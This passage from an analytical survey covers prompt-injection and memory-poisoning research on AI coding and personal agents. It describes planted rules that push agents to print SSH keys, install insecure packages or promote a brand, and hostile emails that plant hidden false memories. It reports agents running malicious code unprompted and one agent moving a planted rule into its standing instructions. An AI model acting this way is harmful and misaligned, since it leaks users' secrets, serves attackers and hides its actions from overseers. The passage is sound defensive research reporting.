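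The press disagreed about the kind of fault. SecurityWeek called it a critical vulnerability, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the way the workflow was set up. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* stressed that no code fix existed. Each description is partly true. An organisation can stop this particular leak by removing the agent's access to private repositories, which it didn't need to answer a public issue, but cannot install a patch that makes the model immune to text in the issues it reads. According to Cross's *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (2026), there were no confirmed reports by September of anyone exploiting GitLost outside the research.

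#### The Azure DevOps finding

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's platform for hosting and building code. Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in a pull request could manipulate a developer's AI coding agent into accessing sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

In the ADK case, the collaborator's account belonged to a bot, and a careful administrator could have removed its collaborator status. In the Azure case, the agent uses the access of a developer who is entitled to the data, so a system that checks only the account can't distinguish what the developer wanted from what the pull request's author wanted. Giving agents separate accounts with fewer permissions would help in both cases, though a developer's assistant often needs much of the developer's access to be useful.

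#### Friendly Fire

Friendly Fire, the attack in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, targets agents that people use for defence. For example, a developer may ask a coding agent to check somebody else's software for security problems before using it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reported that Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov published the work on 8 July.

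The researchers added a disguised malicious program to a copy of geopy, an open-source library for looking up geographic coordinates, along with documentation that made the program seem a normal part of the project's security testing. They then asked Anthropic's Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) for a security review. Both agents ran in modes in which an automated classifier approves routine commands instead of the user. With all four models, the agent ran the malicious program without asking the user.

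In this case, the agent's authority came from being able to run commands on the developer's computer. No account check applied, because the developer had genuinely asked the agent to review the library. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran the program even after recognising that the added files were not part of the original geopy, and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes ran it after recognising that it did not match the source code that came with it.

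The AI Now Institute concludes that developers cannot fix this weakness in the model itself. The attack gives that view some support, because the researchers built it for Sonnet 4.6 and it worked unchanged on the other three models. Roey Eliyahu, head of Salt Security, made the same argument in ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against*, calling the weakness a structural property of how such agents work. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI replied in the same article that the result shouldn't rule out AI for defensive work.

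The evidence doesn't show how great the risk is in practice. Khlaaf and Milanov write that they repeated the attack successfully many times, but they give no success rate and demonstrate it on only one library. They also mention a cruder real case, in which the maintainer of the testing tool jqwik added text telling coding agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The researchers told both companies about Friendly Fire, although it fell outside the companies' disclosure policies. Neither company had commented to ITPro by the time it published.

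### Code and documentation as carriers

Khlaaf and Milanov put the misleading documentation into the library themselves. In a second-order version, a coding agent would read a stranger's issue, write a fix and include some of the stranger's text in a code comment or help page. A maintainer would merge the change, and a different agent with more authority would later read the file while reviewing or extending the project.

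The text would look more trustworthy at each step. In the issue, it would appear under a stranger's name. The commit would be under the name of the project's own agent, and the merge would add a maintainer's approval. The text would then be part of the project's documentation, and an agent that only opened the file would see no trace of the issue. The commit history would still show which account made the change but, as with adk-bot, not who originally wrote the text.

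A commit can also spread further than a comment, because other projects that install the software receive its files. *GitInject* lists comments in third-party code among the inputs to repository agents. Khlaaf and Milanov point out that many projects automatically update third-party packages. If an agent then checks each update for tampering, the check itself puts the planted text into the agent's input, perhaps without any person watching.

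There is evidence for each half of this route. The fix agent in Google's repository read issues that strangers could write and produced code in response, so agents already fill the first role. Friendly Fire shows that documentation in a repository can steer an agent that reads it, which is the second role. But neither study had one agent commit text that later misled another, so this route is plausible but has much less support than the route through comments, where Lisichkin's replica demonstrated the handover from one agent to the next.

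Nobody in these studies measured how often an agent copies planted text into a commit in a form that still works, how often a maintainer then merges it, or how often a later agent finds and follows it. Xie and colleagues measured the corresponding rates for agent memory, but those are a poor substitute because no person reviewed the notes in their experiments. A commit usually needs a maintainer's approval, and other contributors may rewrite the file before any agent reads it. But a file in a popular project can also stay in place for years and have many more readers than one agent's notes.

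The text's location in the repository also matters. An agent has to come across an ordinary help page while working, but coding agents treat certain files as standing instructions for a project. Khlaaf and Milanov got a variant of their attack to work through those files, and they suspect that agents are more lenient towards them even when they come from an untrusted source.

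## What happens when the files that instruct an agent can be changed?

When a coding agent starts work in a project, its harness loads files that the user didn't mention. Some contain advice for the model, such as which tests to run, and others configure the harness. An attacker who changes either kind can redirect the agent, but the changes take effect differently and need different defences.

### Instructions for the model and settings for the harness

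Instruction files are written in ordinary language. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md and OpenAI's Codex reads one called AGENTS.md. In both cases, the harness puts the text into the model's input at the start of every session. In the project with the green heading, a line in AGENTS.md calling for green headings would reach the maintenance agent every night, but the website would change only if the model followed that line.

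The harness acts directly on settings files. These files can define hooks, commands the harness runs at fixed moments, such as at the start of a session or after every edit. They can also register tool servers, programs that give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The harness runs the hooks and starts the servers whether or not the model calls for them. Developers want this because a command that tidies up code is more useful if it runs every time.

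Permission settings fall in between. A project can list tool calls that the agent may make without asking the user. This removes a safeguard, but nothing happens until the model makes one of those calls.

A model that recognises and ignores hostile text therefore protects its user against a changed instruction file, but not against a changed hook. However, a software company can repair a settings flaw with ordinary code, for instance by rejecting certain settings from a project. It cannot repair instruction files in the same way, because they exist to influence the model.

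In its advice on securing Claude Code plug-ins, Red Hat (2026) warns that once a project has registered a tool server, whoever runs the server can change what it returns to the agent without a commit or review in the project.

### Planted rules in instruction files

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested what agents do when one of their files already contains a hostile rule. The researchers planted the rules themselves, so their results cover only the later stages of an attack. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer who uses an agent for programming and personal finance, and wrote the rules to serve three goals.

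For credential theft, a rule in the auto-loaded instruction file required every new program to print the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers, as part of a supposed licence audit. For unauthorised tool use, a note in a file of technical preferences contained a request to install an outdated package with known security flaws. For brand targeting, a rule in a file of general behaviour required the agent to recommend one company's credit card in any answer about money. The harness did not load the preferences and behaviour files automatically, but the main instruction file included an instruction to read them.

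The user made a harmless request, either to add a search algorithm to a small library or to give advice on everyday spending. Claude Code ran with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex ran with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The percentages below are the planted rule's success rates in a single session, over ten trials for each combination.

| Goal | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
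| Credential theft | 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Package installation | 100 | 90 | 0 | 80 |
| Brand targeting | 10 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Mean of the three goals | 63.3 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 60.0 |

The more capable model from each company refused to expose the key but usually installed the flawed package, a step that looks routine when setting up a project. Opus 4.7 declined to install it in only one trial, after noticing that the old version was insecure. GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card every time.

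GPT-5.2 has the lowest mean, but caution doesn't explain its zero for package installation. It accepted the note as legitimate and just didn't run the command. In one example, it left the installation to the user but laundered the planted note within a single workspace, by rewording the requirement and moving it from a file that the agent consulted when it seemed relevant to AGENTS.md, which every session loads.

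### Repeating an attack

Gadgil and colleagues next ran sequences of three sessions, with files carried over from each session to the next. The first session tested the planted rule, the second contained an unrelated request, and the third tested the rule again. The table gives the success rates in the first and third sessions, followed in brackets by the share of sequences after which the planted text was still in the files. All figures are percentages.

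| Model | Credential theft | Package installation | Brand targeting | Mean still in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 60, then 100 (100) | 80, then 10 (100) | 10, then 0 (60) | 86.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0, then 0 (100) | 70, then 90 (100) | 0, then 0 (90) | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30, then 0 (0) | 0, then 0 (100) | 40, then 20 (50) | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0, then 0 (20) | 80, then 10 (100) | 100, then 90 (100) | 73.3 |

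Haiku 4.5 exposed the key more often the second time. The researchers attribute this to key-printing code that the first session had left in a program file, where it later looked to Haiku like an established part of the project. Their other results fit this explanation, since Haiku exposed the key in only 60% or 30% of later sessions when the first session had tested a different rule and so left no such code.

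The steep drops in package installation are less encouraging than they look, because Haiku 4.5 had usually installed the package in the first session and had no need to install it again. GPT-5.5 behaved the same way.

### Refusing to obey and leaving the text in place

A final set of sequences tested two different planted rules one after the other, in all six possible orders. Opus 4.7 obeyed the rules least often, in 18.3% of the testing sessions, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5.2, 41.6% for GPT-5.5 and 52.5% for Haiku 4.5. But both rules were still in the files after 93.3% of Opus 4.7's sequences, the highest share for any model, compared with 23.3% for GPT-5.2.

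Opus left the text in place because it was cautious about editing the user's files. In the example Gadgil and colleagues print, it identified the credit-card rule as a probable injection, ignored it, and offered to delete the lines. It asked first even though the workspace's rules discouraged asking permission for routine updates. The test counts this as persistence, but a real user might well have accepted the offer.

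If the user overlooks the warning, the rule remains for the next session, which may run on a different model. A user near a usage limit may switch to a cheaper model, or the agent may hand part of a job to a helper that runs on one. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key but left the rule in place after all ten repeated sequences, and Haiku 4.5 followed the same rule in most sessions when it was the first model to encounter it. The researchers did not switch models within a sequence, so they did not measure how often this combination does harm.

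Deleting suspicious text without asking has its own risks, because an agent that can freely rewrite its standing instructions will sometimes make a planted one more prominent. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 often replaced the credential rule with one against exposing secrets, which was a good outcome. But the same readiness to edit allowed GPT-5.2 to move the package note into AGENTS.md.

An obvious attack may also protect against a subtle one. Opus installed the flawed package in 70% of sessions after encountering the credit-card rule, but in none after encountering the credential rule. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the credential rule made the model more suspicious of other text. Opus had left that rule in the auto-loaded file, so the later session would have read it too.

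### What the percentages can support

Each goal had its own file, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the file. Package installation may have succeeded so often because the request looked routine, or because the agents trusted a file of technical preferences. For this reason, Gadgil and colleagues warn against comparing rates across goals. The credit-card rule also conflicted with an existing instruction to stay neutral about brands, which Opus cited when it refused. The other two goals did not conflict with an existing instruction in this way. Comparisons between the Claude and GPT models have a similar problem, because each family ran in its own company's harness.

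Ten trials per combination are also too few to estimate rates precisely. GPT-5.5 installed the package in 80% of first sessions in two series, 50% in a third and 40% in a fourth, although all four seem to have begun under the same conditions. A model that failed a quarter of the time would still show no failures in about one of every eighteen sets of ten trials. The evidence on exposing the key is stronger, since neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 exposed it in any of the 70 sessions that tested this.

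### Can outside text get an agent to rewrite its own files?

Gadgil and colleagues planted the rules by hand because they had concluded from an initial exploration that outside content can rarely make an agent overwrite its trusted files. This is surprising, since the behaviour file in the workspace they built told the agent to save anything that might be useful later. However, they do not say how many attempts they made or how many succeeded.

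XSPI-Bench appears to show the opposite, with an average write rate of 77.4%. A smaller test by Wang and colleagues, with the mock shopping page, helps explain the difference.

| | Gadgil and colleagues, early attempts | Xie and colleagues, XSPI-Bench | Wang and colleagues, shopping page |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent system** | Claude Code and Codex | A system modelled on OpenClaw | Claude Code |
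| **Models** | Claude and GPT models in the main study | GLM-5.1, GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.7, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| **How the text arrived** | In outside content | As a request to the agent | On a web page, as an image or as text |
| **Where it had to go** | The user's instruction and behaviour files | Memory and other persistent storage | The agent's own memory |
| **Planted content stored** | Rarely, with no count | 77.4% | 52.5% (image), 60.0% (text) |

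Much of the gap is probably due to how the text reached the agent. An agent with a memory is supposed to save what its user asks it to, whereas an agent that reads the same sentence in a document has to turn a stranger's remark into a standing rule. Even direct requests did not always work: Xie and colleagues found that explicit refusals made up 71.3% of the failed writes.

*Bad Memory* and XSPI-Bench also tested no models in common, and within XSPI-Bench the write rate ranged from 37.0% to 98.8%, depending on the model and domain. The difference in models could therefore explain a large part of the disagreement, even if the attack were the same.

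In the shopping-page test, Claude Code stored instructions from outside content more than half the time after a single viewing, which rules out the simplest explanation, that it does not store such instructions at all. But the text asked for a harmless-looking preference, which went into the agent's own notes. A user's CLAUDE.md may be harder to change because, as Gadgil and colleagues suspect, the model treats it as the user's own work.

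Small changes to the planted text also affect whether an agent stores it. In matched comparisons by Wang and colleagues, agents stored a rule promoting a product 25 to 30 percentage points more often when the product was relevant to the task. They stored a rule about a technical setting 20 points less often when its stated scope did not match the record in front of them. How often agents store planted text will therefore differ between test sets, even if the agents are equally careful.

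The results are compatible if agents obey requests more readily than web pages, and guard their users' files more closely than their own notes. To test that, researchers would need to give one agent the same text both as a request and on a web page, and try each against both kinds of file, which none of these studies did. Until then, 77.4% is a poor estimate of how often a web page can get an agent to rewrite AGENTS.md, and "rarely" is an impression from uncounted attempts. An attacker may not need the agent's help, because people and ordinary programs can change these files too.

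### Settings flaws in Claude Code

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, describe how they found two software flaws, listed in a public register as CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852, and a related problem in hooks. All three involved settings stored in a repository, so everyone who copies the project gets the same configuration. The researchers wrote the hostile settings themselves, and the harness acted on them without any decision by the model.

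With hooks, one approval covered more than users could have known. Claude Code prompted the user to confirm that they trusted the folder, and the wording suggested that it would request approval again before running anything. But once the user agreed, it ran the project's start-up command without further approval. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August 2025.

CVE-2025-59536 allowed a repository to approve its own tool servers. Claude Code started them before the user had answered the trust prompt, so the user had no chance to refuse. Since September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's answer before starting them.

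An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-21852 with only a project setting, which changed the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. Every request contained the user's API key, the credential used to identify and bill the account, and Claude Code sent some of these requests before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Anyone who stole the key could read and change files that colleagues had stored in the same online workspace. In December 2025, Anthropic changed Claude Code to hold back all requests until the user confirms that they trust the project.

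Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that developers tend to see configuration files as descriptions of a project and review them less strictly than code. An outsider could include such a file in an otherwise useful pull request.

### TrustFall and the meaning of consent

These repairs depend heavily on the user's answer to one question. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, a report by the security researcher Rony Utevsky, examines what happens after the user says yes. In Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI, the project's tool servers then start immediately, with all the user's privileges and access to files outside the project. The model does not have to call a tool or even receive a request. Utevsky himself wrote the hostile project used in the report.

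Gemini CLI shows the user a list of the servers by name, and Cursor CLI warns about them without listing them. Claude Code and Copilot CLI only ask whether the user trusts the folder. An earlier version of Claude Code mentioned the servers and let the user trust the folder with the servers switched off, but version 2.1 removed that option.

Anthropic declined to treat this as a flaw. Under its threat model, a user who trusts a folder has accepted the project's whole configuration. Adversa AI does not dispute this boundary, but argues that people can't give informed consent to something the trust dialog does not show. This seems right for the many users who open unfamiliar projects every week. Adversa AI also notes that Anthropic treats comparable settings more strictly. After a flaw published in March 2026, for example, a project can no longer use its settings to skip the trust question.

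The argument from consent is weakest when no person is present. When Claude Code runs in an automated workflow, the harness skips the trust question, and Anthropic's official GitHub integration automatically turns on the project's tool servers. Adversa AI tested this in its own repository, and the server it had planted sent out the runner's stored secrets within seconds. If a workflow processes pull requests from strangers, one of them could supply the configuration.

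### Plugin4Shell

Users can also add plugins to a coding agent from online marketplaces. To prevent later tampering, a marketplace ties each plugin to one reviewed snapshot of its code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the right snapshot but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would install it and report that nothing was wrong.

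In this case, the repository's owner writes the hostile code, and the agent's ordinary installation software installs it. AIR, the security company that found the flaw, stresses in its original disclosure, *Plugin4Shell*, that no marketplace can fix it, so users have to update the agent. Claude Code has included a fix since version 2.1.179, and Codex since 0.146.0. When Constantin wrote in September 2026, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

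### Cisco's demonstration in Claude Code

Researchers at Cisco changed instructions and settings in the same attack. A user asked Claude Code to set up a repository, and the agent offered to install the packages the project needed, which the user approved. One package contained an installation script, as such packages often do. The script overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. It also added a hook that would run before each of the user's requests and add its output to the model's input.

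The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, the instructions that carry the most weight with the model. The researchers first planted an instruction to begin replies with a harmless phrase, and the agent did so every time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended a shared source file and gave no warning.

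In version 2.1.50, Anthropic took users' memories out of the system prompt. This reduces the influence of a planted memory but does not stop an installation script from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately lets programs running under the user's account change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post by one of the Cisco researchers, describes the result as persistent prompt injection from a routine workflow. It is also second-order, but only barely, because the agent neither wrote the hostile text nor read it beforehand. An earlier session only started the program that put the text there.

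### Malicious skills

A skill is a package that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. It contains an instruction file and, often, programs for the agent to run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mixture as a structural weakness, along with the lasting authority a skill gains when a user approves it once.

Snyk (2026), a security company, scanned 3,984 skills from two public marketplaces and confirmed that 76 carried malicious payloads, including some that stole credentials. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which can persuade the agent to run code it would otherwise reject. Snyk found that 1,467 skills had some kind of security flaw, including passwords that an author left in by mistake, but its headline describes these as 1,467 malicious payloads. Its scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills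 on ClawHub, one of the two marketplaces, while the headline gives a figure of 36% of skills. The scholarly version, *Technical Report* (2026), also reports 76 confirmed payloads.

Outside publishers wrote these skills, and one account had published more than 40 that followed the same pattern. Eight malicious skills were still available when Snyk reported in February 2026. Snyk advises users to check their agents' memory files, since a malicious skill can alter them, but it does not say how many did. Li and colleagues mention a later campaign, in July 2026, that reached more than 1.7 million installations.

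### Who did the writing

In none of these six cases did an agent compose the hostile text or settings.

| Case | Who chose the content | What put it in place | Did the model have to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Author of the project's settings | Copying the repository | No |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Author of the project's settings | Copying the repository | No |
| TrustFall | Author of the project's settings | Copying the repository | No |
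| Plugin4Shell | Owner of the plugin's repository | The agent's plugin installer | No |
| Cisco's demonstration | Author of the package | An installation script that the agent started | For the memories, yes; for running the hook, no |
| Malicious skills | Publisher of the skill | The user's installation | For the written instructions, yes |

A coding agent could write the dangerous settings itself, since it can edit and commit a settings file. A second agent that later opened the project would face the same danger as a person who copied it. These sources do not demonstrate this. In the closest example, GPT-5.2 strengthened planted text by transferring the package note to AGENTS.md.

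A harness that only stopped the agent's own editing tool from changing these files would not have prevented any of the six cases. Cisco's script ran as a separate program with the user's privileges, and in the other cases the hostile content arrived with a project, plugin or skill.

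## How does an agent's memory carry instructions from one session to the next?

People write most of an agent's instruction files, but its memory accumulates notes as it works. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare this kind of memory to a diary. The harness keeps the notes outside the model and puts some of them back into its input later. A session does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

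In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues illustrate the risk with an email that falsely suggests a user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might forward one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might also forward every later invoice, even when the email is no longer in its input.

### How notes get written and retrieved

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of writing a note. In some assistants, including ChatGPT, the model calls a memory tool during the conversation. In others, a separate program called a memory manager, such as Mem0, reads the conversation and decides what to keep. The manager can run after the conversation, when the assistant has already read any hostile text.

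Yang and colleagues express writing and retrieval as

*M*(*t*) = *U*(*M*(*t* − 1), *τ*(*t*))

*c*(*t*) = *ρ*(*M*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*))

Here *M*(*t*) is the memory after session *t*, *τ*(*t*) is the record of that session, and *U* is the process that turns the record into notes. At the start of a session, *ρ* selects the notes *c*(*t*) relevant to the user's request *x*(*t*). The session record contains the results of tool calls as well as the user's messages, so a stranger's email reaches *U* by the same path as the user's words.

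Many systems select notes by similarity of meaning. They convert the request *q* and each note *m* into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compare these with a measure called cosine similarity:

similarity(*q*, *m*) = *e*(*q*) · *e*(*m*) / (|*e*(*q*)| |*e*(*m*)|)

where *e*(*q*) and *e*(*m*) are the embeddings. The system then returns the *k* notes with the highest scores. If *k* is 3, a planted note about invoices comes back only when fewer than three other notes match the request better. Pulipaka and colleagues also describe systems in which a second model picks the notes, and others that put every memory into the input.

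### One email to a monitored inbox

The simplest way to plant text in an agent's memory is to ask the agent to remember something. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with email, because anyone who knows a user's address can send one. For their attack, called MemGhost, they trained a language model on a simulated agent and had it write one email for each case. The email arrived among harmless ones in an inbox that the target agent checked. The attacker had no access to the agent and could not see how it reacted.

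An attack counted as a full success only if the agent stored a false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and behaved as the attacker wanted in a later session. The researchers ran 56 cases on each model in two situations, a background check started by a timer and a check requested by the user. The table gives the percentages.

| Model | Stored, background | Full success, background | Stored, user's request | Full success, user's request |
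|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4 | 87.5 | 94.6 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 71.4 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 71.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 21.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 42.9 |

MiniMax-M2.5 stored almost every false memory when the user had asked for the check, but it usually revealed the attack by including its private reasoning in the reply. In another test, the user asked the agent to report what it had done, which mostly exposed the attack without preventing it. Full success with GPT-5.4 on the OpenClaw harness fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected its later behaviour in 48.2%.

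The rates are high partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose their cases. They wrote 200 candidates, placed each false memory directly into the store of an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and drew the 56 test cases from the 108 that changed its behaviour. The other 92 candidates would presumably have failed by email too, and counting them as failures would reduce the 87.5% rate for the same agent and model to about 47%.

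### Documents and automatic notes

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls material that a user shares with an assistant, such as a document or web page, and tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The researchers used 700 combinations of document and planted memory. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as favouring a brand, and 200 concerned actions with tools, such as where to upload files. The table shows how often the planted memory was saved, in per cent, when the model wrote the notes and when a separate manager did.

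| Model | Behaviour, model writes | Behaviour, manager writes | Actions, model writes | Actions, manager writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

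The manager stored planted memories less often than the model did in every case, but with five of the six models it still stored about half or more of them. It saves notes by design, so no one had to ask it to remember anything. The harness also affected the results, with GPT-5.5 storing nearly everything in a harness modelled on OpenAI's own and less in those modelled on Claude's and Gemini's.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. These results show that the attack can work outside a laboratory copy. They don't contradict Claude's low rates in the table, because the researchers picked these attacks from ones that had already worked.

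In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to planted text when an agent automatically turns each session into notes. Their attacker controlled a web page, and the agents ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. They measured how often the agent carried out a planted command during later, unrelated tasks. The rate was about 77% when the agent's memory held a raw history of earlier sessions, about 12% when the agent rewrote the history as reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it refined the history into lessons.

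Rewriting seems to have removed much of the planted text as noise. The researchers still don't consider it a defence, because a command that survives may become a permanent rule. Memories that kept only recent material did not reliably remove the planted text either, because the text could make the agent renew it before it dropped out.

The abstract of *Zombie Agents* describes a one-time injection becoming a lasting compromise. In the experiments with searchable memory, however, the agent first went through 300 tasks designed to lead it to the malicious page, and about 240 copies of the planted text accumulated in a database of 3,000 entries. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about what would happen after a single chance visit.

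### Past tasks as examples to imitate

Some agents save records of completed tasks so that they can repeat what worked. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this. An attacker who can edit a file such as a README, the introductory page of a software project, adds false records of successful tasks. An agent that reads the file saves these records as its own experience. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves them and follows the unsafe procedure they describe. The attack works without a special trigger in the user's later request, and its effect lasts until someone clears the memory.

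Unlike a planted order, a planted example need not contain anything that looks like an instruction. The agent follows it because this kind of memory is designed for imitating past successes.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well false examples in an agent's memory work as an attack. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker could only send queries and see the answers, like any other user. They tested it on a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, each with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and on a medical records agent with GPT-4. In one medical test, the attacker's queries led the agent to save examples in which it answered questions about one patient with another patient's data.

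On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the false record the attacker wanted. In 76.8% of later test queries about the targeted patient, product or term, the agent repeated the false reasoning. That rate ranged from 57.0% on one medical database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. It measures faulty reasoning in a test, which might not lead to harm in real use.

### Memory shared between users or agents

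MINJA works because all users of the agent share one memory. Dong and colleagues assume this and note that many agent systems are built this way, partly because a larger pool of past tasks makes the agent more useful. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to pose as the victim, for example by taking over the victim's account.

When people share an agent's memory, injected text can also harm someone other than the person who let it in. In a scenario from *Zombie Agents*, a company's support agent reads a web page while working on one employee's ticket and saves a note on what solved the problem. Days later, another employee who had nothing to do with the page opens an unrelated ticket, and the note makes the agent send part of that ticket to an outsider.

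Agents can also share a store. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied always-on personal agents such as OpenClaw in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. Ten of their 406 test tasks involve agents with a common workspace. One agent reviews a project's settings for a legitimate reason and saves the result, including passwords. Another agent, started later for a different job, loads the passwords with the rest of the saved result. The tasks concern secrets rather than instructions, but an instruction in the shared files could reach a later agent in the same way.

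Agents that share a store may also have different powers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical company in which some agents can only draft text while others hold credentials for its code and cloud services. A drafting agent can do little with a planted rule, but it can pass the rule on to an agent with credentials. None of the planted-memory experiments described here measured this transfer from a less powerful agent to a more powerful one. In MINJA, for instance, the same agent served the attacker and the victim.

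### Stored notes and later effects

A success rate for memory attacks can measure how often a note is stored, an answer changes or a harmful action occurs, or sometimes a mixture of these. Niu and colleagues ran 60 tasks on what they call persistent state exploitation, with five models on OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. The success rate ranged from 10.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw to 80.0% for GPT-5.1-Codex on NemoClaw.

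Only half of the 60 tasks plant an instruction in memory. In 20 of these, the agent processes a document or email with a hidden directive, such as one to show settings without masking the passwords, and the researchers restart the agent before testing it again. In the other 10, a malicious skill writes directly to the memory file. Of the remaining 30 tasks, 20 involve ordinary work that leaves passwords in the agent's notes, and 10 change the platform's settings.

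The success rates also appear to include notes that had no later effect. Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw has a success rate of 18.3%, or 11 tasks, but an average security score of 0.93 out of 1. A task loses 0.4 if the planted content persists and 0.6 if it changes later behaviour. Eleven tasks that each lost only 0.4 would produce that average, so the planted content here seems to have persisted without influencing the agent. The study elsewhere describes these tasks as all-or-nothing, which does not fit the published scores.

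The platform made a large difference, but the direction depended on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw, which adds security features, reduced the rate for GPT-5.4 from 76.7% to 30.0% but raised it for Opus 4.6 from 10.0% to 31.7%.

### Why a planted note looks like the agent's own knowledge

Claw-like agents store their memory in plain text files, and nothing verifies who wrote each line. Niu and colleagues point out that an agent loads these files as authoritative when it starts, and treats a line an attacker added just like one it wrote itself.

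The agent often writes the memory entry itself. In the MemGhost tests, for example, it read the email and then composed the memory. A record naming the agent as the author would be correct but would leave out the email's sender, much as GitHub correctly attributed comments to adk-bot. A related problem is what happens to the record of origin when a system condenses a long conversation.

A note can also mislead a model by appearing to describe the user. Pulipaka and colleagues planted memories about the user, such as a liking for a certain brand of drink. A model that later reads such a memory sees what looks like information about the user, although the user never supplied it. They found that planted memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a requirement of the job. The model could then follow the memory while appearing to do exactly what the user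 had asked.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to store something from "activation authority", the right to let it influence a later decision. A user may want an agent to keep a supplier's email for reference without wanting the email to determine where payments go. Many memory systems don't make this distinction, so a text can gain authority just by being saved and retrieved.

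### Investigating after a delay

Suppose the email about invoices arrives in July and the company notices the forwarding in October. The October session shows the agent receiving a normal request and following a note about the user's preferences, but it doesn't include the email. To find the email, an investigator would need to know when the note first appeared and what the agent was reading at the time.

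Users probably didn't notice anything in July. Zhang and colleagues observe that personal agents normally hide their tool calls from the chat, and that background runs may produce no message. The notes also build up over weeks, and some are in databases that people cannot easily read.

Matsuoka adds that a tampered model, a planted memory, a malicious plugin and hostile text in the current session can all lead to the same harmful tool call, but each requires different evidence and a different repair. Replacing the model or deleting the email leaves the planted memory in place, and restoring a backup may bring it back. The person who plants a memory may also not be the one who later triggers it.

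*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, warns against examining only the original event and the final behaviour, because the decisive change may have happened in between, when a piece of text became a preference or a rule. Blocking one bad action also doesn't prove that its cause is gone. The survey finds little evidence on whether a repair removes later notes derived from a planted one.

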